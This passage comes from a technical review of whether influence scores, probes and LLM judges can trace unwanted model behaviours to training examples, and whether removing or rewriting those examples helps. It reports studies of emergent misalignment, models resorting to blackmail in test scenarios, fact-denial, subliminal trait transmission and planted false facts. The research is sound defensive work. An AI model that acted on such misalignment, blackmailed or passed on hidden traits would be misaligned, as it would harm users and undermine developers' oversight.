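In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest produced an instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at the smallest fractions, but the difference was within the error bars. All these differences in the evil score are small on its 100-point scale.

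These experiments provide evidence only about groups of examples. When half the examples are harmful, filtering with an error-prone ranking can still remove mostly harmful data. Finding ten harmful examples among 300 is harder. The auditor also has to choose the concept in advance. An auditor who suspects flattery can use the method to find its sources, but the method provides no direction v for a side effect that nobody has thought of.

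### What it means to predict retraining

The simplest way to check an example's influence score is to retrain the model without that example, repeating the test with many random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2, a small model. Before computing any scores, the researchers picked 50 of the 1,024 training passages at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 models. Models with the same seed shared starting weights and data order, so the missing passage was the only planned difference between them.

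The same number of three-epoch runs on a set of 300 examples would process about 2.3 million examples, little more than two epochs of training on a mix of a million examples.

A common substitute is the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it from 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The method being tested predicts each model's loss on a new text by adding up the scores it gave the examples in that model's half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

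A high correlation is little evidence that a method estimates the size of effects or the influence of single examples accurately. In the one-number model, the estimated effect of removing half the data is always exactly half the true effect, so the estimates would rank all the halves correctly and correlate perfectly with the true effects. Errors in the scores of single examples can also cancel out when a method adds up hundreds of scores.

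### Tests on small fine-tuning sets

The results most relevant to small alignment sets are discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models with LoRA on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2 7B complied with 0.48% of harmful test requests after training on harmless data alone, and with 90.48% after training on 230 harmless and 20 harmful examples.

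The researchers then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned model and checked how often the training example with the highest score was one of the 20. They tested gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf, a fast approximation designed for LoRA. They also tested a method that uses no gradients and simply looks for training examples whose final hidden state, the model's internal summary of the text, resembles that of the response. The table shows the results for Llama 2. (The paper's text gives 120 and 240 harmless examples for the two larger sets, but its results list 60 and 230.)

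| Harmful examples | Random pick | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 80 | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 of 250 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, all three influence methods did worse than a random pick. For a response about insider trading, for example, DataInf gave its highest score to an example about recycling paper. With Mistral 7B, the influence methods did a little better than chance, at 10% to 21%. A few harmless examples with very large gradients could explain the Llama result. Dai and colleagues normalize gradients to keep such examples from dominating.

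Hidden-state similarity found the right examples because they resembled the response. It didn't measure their effect, so it would be less likely to find the cause of a behavior that doesn't resemble its training data. Even here, it was much better at ranking one harmful example first than at finding the rest. In the largest set, its top 20 included about half of the harmful examples for Llama and 16% for Mistral.

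Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, with damping, the inverse of a large Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the more elaborate methods do little more than compare gradients. Second, fine-tuning may not have converged. Third, they argue that changes in weights do not correspond to changes in behavior, since training on harmless data moved the weights as far as training on harmful data did. This last argument is weak because they compare only how far the weights moved, whereas an influence score multiplies the movement by ∇f and so also depends on its direction.

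In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared in each method's top N. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Most other gradient methods did poorly throughout, and a simple keyword search beat them all in most settings.

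Part of this decline may accurately reflect what retraining would show. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one and retraining would barely change the model, so that document's true score is close to zero and easily lost in the noise. Such a score doesn't tell an auditor which documents taught the fact.

Yu and colleagues found another cause in the gradient. The gradient of the usual loss, −ln p, contains a factor of (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A token predicted with 99% probability therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. They removed the factor by using the loss −ln[p/(1 − p)], and then scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage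 points, depending on the method. However, the invented facts had one-token answers, and a tendency such as excessive candor may span a whole response.

### Controlled tests in pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish where a behavior came from. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test questions that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for those questions came from the removed data.

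| What the model had learned | Removed sentences among the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 51% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. Keyword search always found the right sentences for "himself" but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests.

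Many of the apparent misses were relevant in a looser sense. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to comparing gradients by direction alone, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence. The experiments used one random seed.

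Each of these scores was the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on an almost identical incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. An auditor can use the same kind of contrast by setting f to the log-probability of the response about the archive minus that of the response that states "1743", which removes much of what the two responses have in common.

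### Different methods give different rankings

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 LoRA-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, and it was never above 65% between a gradient method and one of another kind.

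Even gradient methods with and without a Hessian correction produced full rankings with almost no correlation, although their pairwise choices were predictable. The pairwise test fits a coefficient for each test question, so it can count two opposite rankings as agreement. The study doesn't compare any method with retraining, so we can't tell from it which ranking is right. Because the rankings differ so much, an auditor who reads the top 20 examples from one method would often read a different 20 with another.

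Schoenegger and Roth read the neighboring examples by hand and found that gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods often returned refusals and answers about the model's knowledge cutoff together, even though they had no subject in common. Such methods may therefore help find examples that teach a similar way of responding across different topics, which a keyword search would miss.

### What a small set makes easier and harder

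With 300 examples, a researcher can compute every gradient without first filtering candidates by shared vocabulary. The researcher can also save the weights after each of the 90 updates, which takes about 5 GB with 200 rank-16 adapters, so TracIn can use every step of the run instead of a few. Retraining takes little compute, so the researcher can measure how accurate the scores are on that particular set rather than relying on results from other models.

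But the approximations are likely to be less accurate with a small dataset. Each example is a larger share of the data, so a linear estimate of its effect has to extrapolate further, especially for a group of examples. Training for several epochs on the same responses also pushes the model's predictions toward certainty, which shrinks the gradients the method depends on. Yu and colleagues didn't test the effect of additional epochs, but their formula suggests that scores from an early checkpoint could be more informative than scores from the last one.

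A small dataset also provides less data for estimating the curvature. If TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers, 300 examples can provide information about the curvature in at most 300 of those 4,096 directions. In the rest, the result depends on the damping the researcher chose. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reports unreliable influence scores even for a simple logistic model and suggests that the extremely small training set may have made the curvature estimates unstable.

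If the 300 examples are part of a larger mix, most of these advantages disappear. The curvature then depends on the whole mix, and a score for the SFT stage leaves out the effect of any copies in midtraining. Even when a score accurately estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, it may not accurately estimate the effect of deleting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of filtering the data.

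## What happens when suspect examples are removed or rewritten

The most direct check on an influence score is a retraining test without the suspect examples. The result needs a comparison, though, because deleting any examples at all changes a model a little. If the number of epochs stays the same, a smaller dataset also means fewer updates, as *LoRIF* points out. Researchers therefore delete equally many random examples in a second run and compare the results:

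effect of the selection = B(random removal) − B(targeted removal)

where B is how often the retrained model shows the behavior.

*MM-DataLoop* (2026) compared deleting flagged examples with deleting random ones, using a model that handles both images and text. Deleting 9,967 examples that an automatic checker had flagged raised the average benchmark score by 0.49 points, to 62.95. Three runs that each deleted about as many random examples averaged 62.74, and one of them reached 62.93. So more than half of the gain seems to have come from deleting examples, regardless of which ones.

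### The Olmo 3 filtering study

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, ran this test on ordinary post-training data. Repeating Olmo 3's full SFT stage many times would have taken too much compute, so they used a smaller version. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model. The sample kept the proportions of the data categories but left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

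They chose seven behaviors that emerged after SFT, which they had found with SURF and by asking the model many questions. For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses. The last column of the table gives the result of a later experiment in which they trained only on coding problems.

| Behavior | What the model does | After training on coding problems alone |
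|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Sets "on the one hand" against "on the other hand" | Appeared |
| Ethical frameworks | Refers to theories such as utilitarianism | Appeared |
| Liberal lean | Gives more politically liberal responses | Appeared |
| China-friendly | Gives responses closer to the Chinese Communist Party's positions | Appeared |
| Bold formatting | Uses bold type and other markup | Appeared less strongly |
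| Validating feelings | Tells users that their feelings are valid | Appeared less strongly |
| Refusal | Declines harmful requests and redirects the user | Did not increase |

Rosser and Lee scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behavior in four ways:

- **EK-FAC** is the influence-function approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. It took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.
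- **Activation shift** compares the model before and after SFT. Let h₀(x) and h₁(x) be its average activations on a text x at those two points. The researchers averaged h₁ − h₀ over prompts that bring out the behavior and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction v. An example's score is v · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)]. They adapted this from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026).
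- **The probe** needs examples of the behavior. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote some responses that strongly showed it and others that clearly lacked it, and a logistic regression found the direction w that best separated their activations. An example's score is w · [h(x) − μ], where h(x) is its average activation and μ is the average over the training set.
- **The LLM judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated from −5 to 5 how much the response might encourage the behavior.

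For each method and behavior, they removed the top 10% of examples (about 2,500), retrained the adapter and compared the result with random removal. They then repeated this with the top 25%.

Filtering rarely beat random removal. Removing 10% of the examples by filtering did no better for any behavior except refusal, and the results at 25% were much the same. Filtering with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but training had largely failed to turn that model into an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on everything else. In one case, Rosser and Lee used the judge's scores for the both-sides behavior to remove progressively more examples, but the behavior declined no faster than with random removal.

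The most striking case is the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and removing 2,500 examples did not reduce the model's use of the phrase.

The judge's instructions may have hurt its performance. It was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for patterns such as compliance, deference and hedging. Only the rubric changed from one behavior to another. Those patterns are clearly related to the both-sides behavior but have little to do with bold type. However, the other three methods didn't use these instructions, and they also failed.

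### A control with a known cause

To check whether the scoring methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee also tested them on a dataset where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. GPT-4o then judged 800 responses from each retrained model.

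| Examples removed | Finance examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random half | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Top half by activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Top half by probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Top half by LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| All finance examples | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

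The judge and the probe clearly work here. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could be chance. EK-FAC also removed more of the finance examples than activation shift did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. Perhaps it missed the more harmful examples, or the two training runs differed by chance.

Removing examples at random lowered the misalignment rate by almost five points even though half of the remaining examples were harmful, presumably because the training run was half as long. EK-FAC would look fairly effective without this random-removal baseline.

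The control was a much easier problem than the main experiment. Half of the data was harmful, all of it came from one source, and bad financial advice is easy for a language model to recognize. The result shows that the judge and the probe can find a large, distinctive cause, but it is only weak evidence that they could find ten harmful examples among 300.

### Why most of the behaviors survived

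When Rosser and Lee trained the adapter only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, most of the behaviors still appeared. Coding problems contain little about politics or people's feelings, so the model is very unlikely to have learned its liberal lean from examples of liberal views.

They suspect that the model had already learned one or more assistant characters, with habits of their own, in midtraining, and that SFT elicited these behaviors. Almost any set of assistant responses could then bring out such a character along with all its habits. If so, deleting the examples that show one habit does little to remove it, because the remaining examples bring out the same character.

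Rosser and Lee also consider whether SFT did teach the behaviors, but through weak signals spread over all the data. To distinguish this from elicitation, they started the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", with no further training. This narrowed the gap with the fine-tuned model on most behaviors, as did counting only the midtrained model's responses that read like an assistant's. The gap closed completely for some behaviors, which favors elicitation. A gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviors that coding problems brought out least.

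They then repeated part of the experiment, starting from a version of Olmo 3 from before midtraining and training it four times as long. If midtraining was responsible, filtering should work better on this model. Filtering did work somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal. But most of the behaviors still appeared after SFT, and they tested filtering on only two of them, so midtraining may be only part of the explanation.

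Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems alone, but the increase returned when Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Removing the examples weakened the behavior and adding them restored it, which is the best causal evidence in the study. But a quarter of the data is more than 6,000 examples, so this doesn't show that a few hundred were responsible.

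Rosser and Lee stripped the double asterisks that mark bold type from the training data, but the retrained model used bold in as many responses as before. This result is harder to explain, because training on plain text should make bold at least slightly less likely. By contrast, when Murray and colleagues deleted "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's data, the model never used the phrase. A phrase that specific probably came only from the SFT data, whereas bold type is common in the other text a model is trained on. Even so, the bold result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

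### How far the study reaches

The most serious limitation of the study's scaled-down setup for auditing small datasets is its sampling. If a model learned a behavior from 300 examples in the full SFT data, a 1% sample would contain about three of them, and a model trained on that sample might never show the behavior. The study could therefore easily miss cases like Tülu 3, which learned to deny true facts from roughly 250 questions and made this error less when trained on fewer of them.

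Only 49% of the cheaper model's responses to the test questions were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained model and 98% for the published Olmo 3. Any removal that made the model slightly better or worse at acting like an assistant would shift its scores on all seven behaviors, which could hide a modest effect of the removed examples.

Using LoRA may have biased the results toward elicitation, since models trained with it tend to stay closer to what they learned in pretraining. With 100 questions, the measured rate of a behavior that appears in half the responses has a standard error of five percentage points for each model, so a ten-point difference between two models could be chance. Rosser and Lee don't describe repeating the runs with different random seeds. The study is good evidence that broad assistant habits can persist after thousands of examples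 are removed, but much less evidence about narrow behaviors.

### Rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deletion with two other interventions. It tests them on declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, a behavior close to that of the church-bell examples. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 examples from the version of the Tülu 3 SFT mix made for OLMo 2. They selected the 1,600 that should most strengthen the behavior and the 1,600 that should most weaken it, each 2.5% of the data.

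They then retrained four models, keeping the order of the data fixed. In some runs they deleted the selected examples, and in others they doubled their weight in the loss. In the rest they kept the prompts but replaced each response with either one of 80 stock admissions, such as "I am unable to provide a useful response", or one of 20 stock promises to comply.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead didn't make the effects more regular. Replacing the responses moved the behavior in the intended direction, and replacing more of them generally moved it further. The table shows how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions after the researchers inserted the stock admissions.

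| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | 1,600 predicted to strengthen it, rewritten | 1,600 predicted to weaken it, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also declined more questions they could have answered. The share of OLMo 2 7B's admissions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% in the last column.

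Deleting an example only removes its gradient from the updates, and that gradient may already be close to zero if the model predicts the original response well. Rewriting the example also adds a new gradient, which can be large.

For the same reason, a successful rewrite doesn't prove that the original examples caused the behavior. It shows that their prompts are useful for teaching a different one. Rewriting the examples selected by influence scores had a larger and longer-lasting effect than rewriting those selected by TRAK or plain gradient similarity. Rankings from OLMo 2 1B also generally worked better than random choice on the other three models, so a developer might be able to compute the scores on a small model.

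In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, inserting stock responses weakened refusal even when the examples were chosen at random. OLMo 2 7B scored 84.1% on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. Its score fell to 63.1% after the researchers put promises to comply into 1,600 random examples, and to 41.6% when they put the promises into the examples expected to strengthen refusal most. Deleting those same examples left the score at 82.5%, slightly higher than the 80.6% after random deletion. Rewriting examples to encourage refusal made the model refuse more harmful requests, but its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6% to as low as 25.2%.

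### Deleted examples leave a gap that other data fills

Stock phrases are a crude replacement, but the same contrast appears when another model writes full responses. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers studied two behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base model on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, with responses written either by Gemini 3.1 Pro or by the models Ai2 had used. Both behaviors appeared after training on the Gemini responses but were largely absent after training on Ai2's.

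The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Ai2's for the rest was enough to make the model doubt the date, while the reverse mix removed the habit. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's responses for the rest left the habit almost unchanged. The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

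In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) found the same for blackmail with publicly available models. He trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 20,000 responses from Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in almost every trial. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 25.8%, with a range of 21% to 31% across three random seeds. Deleting the 844 roleplay examples left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing their responses with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, lowered it to 8.7%.

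Deleting the roleplay examples leaves the model to generalize from the teacher's other responses, while replacing them directly shows it a different way to act in a roleplay. The counterexamples that Murray and colleagues added to Tülu 3's data probably worked similarly.

Conmy's experiment on Chinese censorship shows that a behavior can persist after every flagged example is removed. He trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 responses from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A classifier flagged only four of the responses as sensitive. With those four removed, the trained model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. When Conmy then added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, the rate fell to around 5%. With Qwen's own answers to those questions, it rose to 48%. So 660 examples could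 change the behavior substantially, even though the classifier had found almost nothing to remove from the original data. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political content in the 20,000 responses may have caused the denials, in which case the classifier was set up to flag the wrong content.

A deletion test can therefore give a false negative. Google DeepMind notes that methods for predicting the effect of removing a few examples are poorly suited to behaviors that any large enough part of the data can produce. An auditor who sees no change after deleting a group of examples doesn't know whether that group could have produced the behavior by itself. To find out, the auditor could train the model with the group's original responses and neutral responses for all other examples.

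### Pruning preference data

Results with preference data depend heavily on what the researchers measure. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried to improve a reward model's overall accuracy. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, a public dataset in which people chose the better one in each pair. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with a rank-8 LoRA adapter, estimated how each pair affected the loss on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst 10% and retrained.

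Removing the lowest-ranked pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on everything. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that this gain was not statistically significant, and with 1,000 test pairs the standard error is also about 1.5 percentage points. Removing the pairs that seemed most helpful had a much larger effect. Without the top 30%, accuracy fell to chance when pairs were ranked by gradient similarity and to about 56% when they were ranked by influence functions. The rankings were therefore informative, but the lowest-ranked pairs were doing little harm. The experiment was also unusual because the reward model was given only the summaries and not the original posts, so the accuracy of a summary couldn't be checked against its post.

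Goodfire, an interpretability company, got a much larger effect by targeting one behavior. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests that came with a formatting demand, such as a 50-word limit, but afterwards it often complied. The researchers represented this change as a direction in the model's activations. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they measured how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that direction.

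Removing the 30,000 closest pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the labels on those pairs cut them by 78%. Dropping the data from four of the 20 models that had written the dataset's responses cut harmful responses by 84%. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. A person reading those pairs would have noticed the problem, but they were hard to find among 378,000. Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30. For the smallest removals, though, an LLM judge and a gradient-based method worked better than the probe.

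### When removal should work

Suppose that k examples in a dataset support a behavior and that its strength levels off as k grows:

s(k) = k / (k + h)

Here h is the number of examples that brings the behavior to half its full strength. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the same filter can succeed in one case and fail in another. If h is 20 and 50 examples support the behavior, its strength is 71%, and removing 90% of them lowers it to 20%. If 1,000 examples support it, the strength is 98%, and removing 90% of them still leaves 83%. For an elicited behavior, every assistant-like example may count as support. Removing a quarter of 25,000 examples would then change the strength very little, even with a good ranking.

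Removal should therefore work best on something narrow that the model learned from a few examples and could not have learned elsewhere. A planted false fact is the clearest case. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers inserted false facts into the training data and ranked the training examples for each fact using data attribution methods and simpler baselines. They then removed each method's top ten examples for each fact and retrained the model. It gave the false answers less often, especially when an attribution method had produced the ranking.

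Bhalla and colleagues tried removing only the tokens within an example that express an unwanted trait. This worked when the trait was confined to short passages, but other interventions worked better when it was spread through whole responses.

Suspect examples are harder to remove when the dataset contains copies of them, because any copies that remain can maintain the behavior. Tests by Yu and colleagues showed that the copies are also harder to find.

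Even when the causes of a behavior are spread across many examples, removing them can help if the developer is willing to lose a lot of data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They removed the top 20%, nearly 190,000 examples. This cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that gets models to comply with harmful requests, by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Most capability scores held steady or improved.

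Many of the removed examples, such as failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, looked harmless, and the gradient method did better than an LLM judge. In the risky-finance control, the judge did much better than the gradient method. A judge has an advantage when the problem is visible in the text, while gradients can sometimes detect an effect that the text doesn't reveal.

Most of these successes on realistic data involve refusal or compliance with harmful requests. This may be because post-training data contains many explicit refusals, while coding and math data contains few, so a model has to learn which requests to turn down from a recognizable part of the data. The same may not be true of flattery or political lean.

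A developer who trains on only 300 examples can test for elicitation directly by training the same base model on 300 unrelated examples and measuring the behavior again, as the coding-only experiment suggests. If the behavior is just as strong, deleting examples from the original set is unlikely to remove it, and the developer will need to add examples that show the model what to do instead.

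## Predicting side effects by reading the data before training

A reviewer who reads a dataset before training has to predict from the examples alone what the model will learn, whereas a retraining test starts with a behavior that someone has already noticed in a trained model. Sometimes the prediction is easy. Anyone who read the church-bell examples would expect the model to admit ignorance more often. Side effects, which are changes in behavior outside the subject matter of the data, are harder to predict, and researchers have found several that few readers would have guessed.

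### Three known surprises

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with responses that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code framed as educational had this effect. A reviewer who inspected only the code would therefore have missed the difference in framing.

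In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of the eight datasets made the model broadly misaligned. After training on the car maintenance answers, for example, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but the scoring excluded absurd responses, which were more common after training on obviously wrong answers.

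Harmless data can have side effects. Betley and coauthors trained models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to respond as if they lived in the 19th century. The researchers called such effects weird generalization. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "write like a person of that period", and the models learned the broad one.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the text contains no visible trace of the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure:

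1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues random sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the system prompt.

The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. A reviewer could read all 10,000 sequences and find nothing about cats.

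### How many examples it takes, and how few reverse it

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Incorrect health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the set (1,500 examples), while insecure code had to make up 75% (4,500). They point out that deliberate attacks can work with much smaller shares, so these figures are not lower limits.

Much smaller sets can also have side effects, even when no one intends an attack. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) worked with sets of about 150 examples. In their first round of tests, the smallest set that increased an unwanted behavior had 115 examples, though the effects of such sets are often weak.

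Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code 35 more updates on secure code, with four examples each (the paper reports a total of 120 examples, not 140). Misaligned responses fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviors had not quite returned to their original level even after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misbehavior without fully undoing the original training.

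Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found an even faster recovery in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned during the third phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues report that when they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the third phase could misalign the model again. Their experiments covered one model and mostly one dataset, so they don't refute the result for GPT-4o. They suggest that a developer who tries to repair a model with a few hundred good examples should check whether those examples also differ from the bad ones in length or format.

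### Why narrow data can have broad effects

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making that advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned responses, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. This is good causal evidence that the feature contributes to the behavior, but weaker evidence that a single persona is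 responsible, since several features related to sarcasm had similar effects and different datasets activated different mixtures of features.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts inside the original model:

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

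Here h(x) is the model's activation at the end of prompt x, μ is the average activation over the training prompts, and cos measures how similar their directions are. After fine-tuning, the models behaved worst on the prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and a score for evil responses averaged −0.73. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so distance predicts any single response less well.

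A reviewer can use distance to decide which questions to test first, but not to judge whether a dataset is harmful, because distance is calculated only from the prompts. A dataset with correct answers to the same medical questions would have exactly the same distances.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets but kept the content the same, for example by turning bad medical advice into Python functions that return it. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational ones. A reviewer who looks only for harmful content would rate the two versions about equally risky.

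The main argument against personas is that models prompted to act evil don't show the same pattern, with an average correlation between distance and evil of −0.08. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. The persona account also doesn't require a model to play the character equally in every conversation, so the two explanations may be compatible. The strength of the effect also depends on the training run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that, in most cases, misalignment grew as the model's loss on the narrow data fell.

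Subliminal learning needs a different explanation, because random-looking numbers don't describe any character. Zur and colleagues propose that raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of unrelated ones, so learning the teacher's numbers could make "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to the tokens on which teacher and student make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

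Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its responses with the default system prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A test without the training system prompt could therefore miss a trait the model has learned. Nief and colleagues call the channel fragile, but they could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

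### Thousands of datasets with side effects

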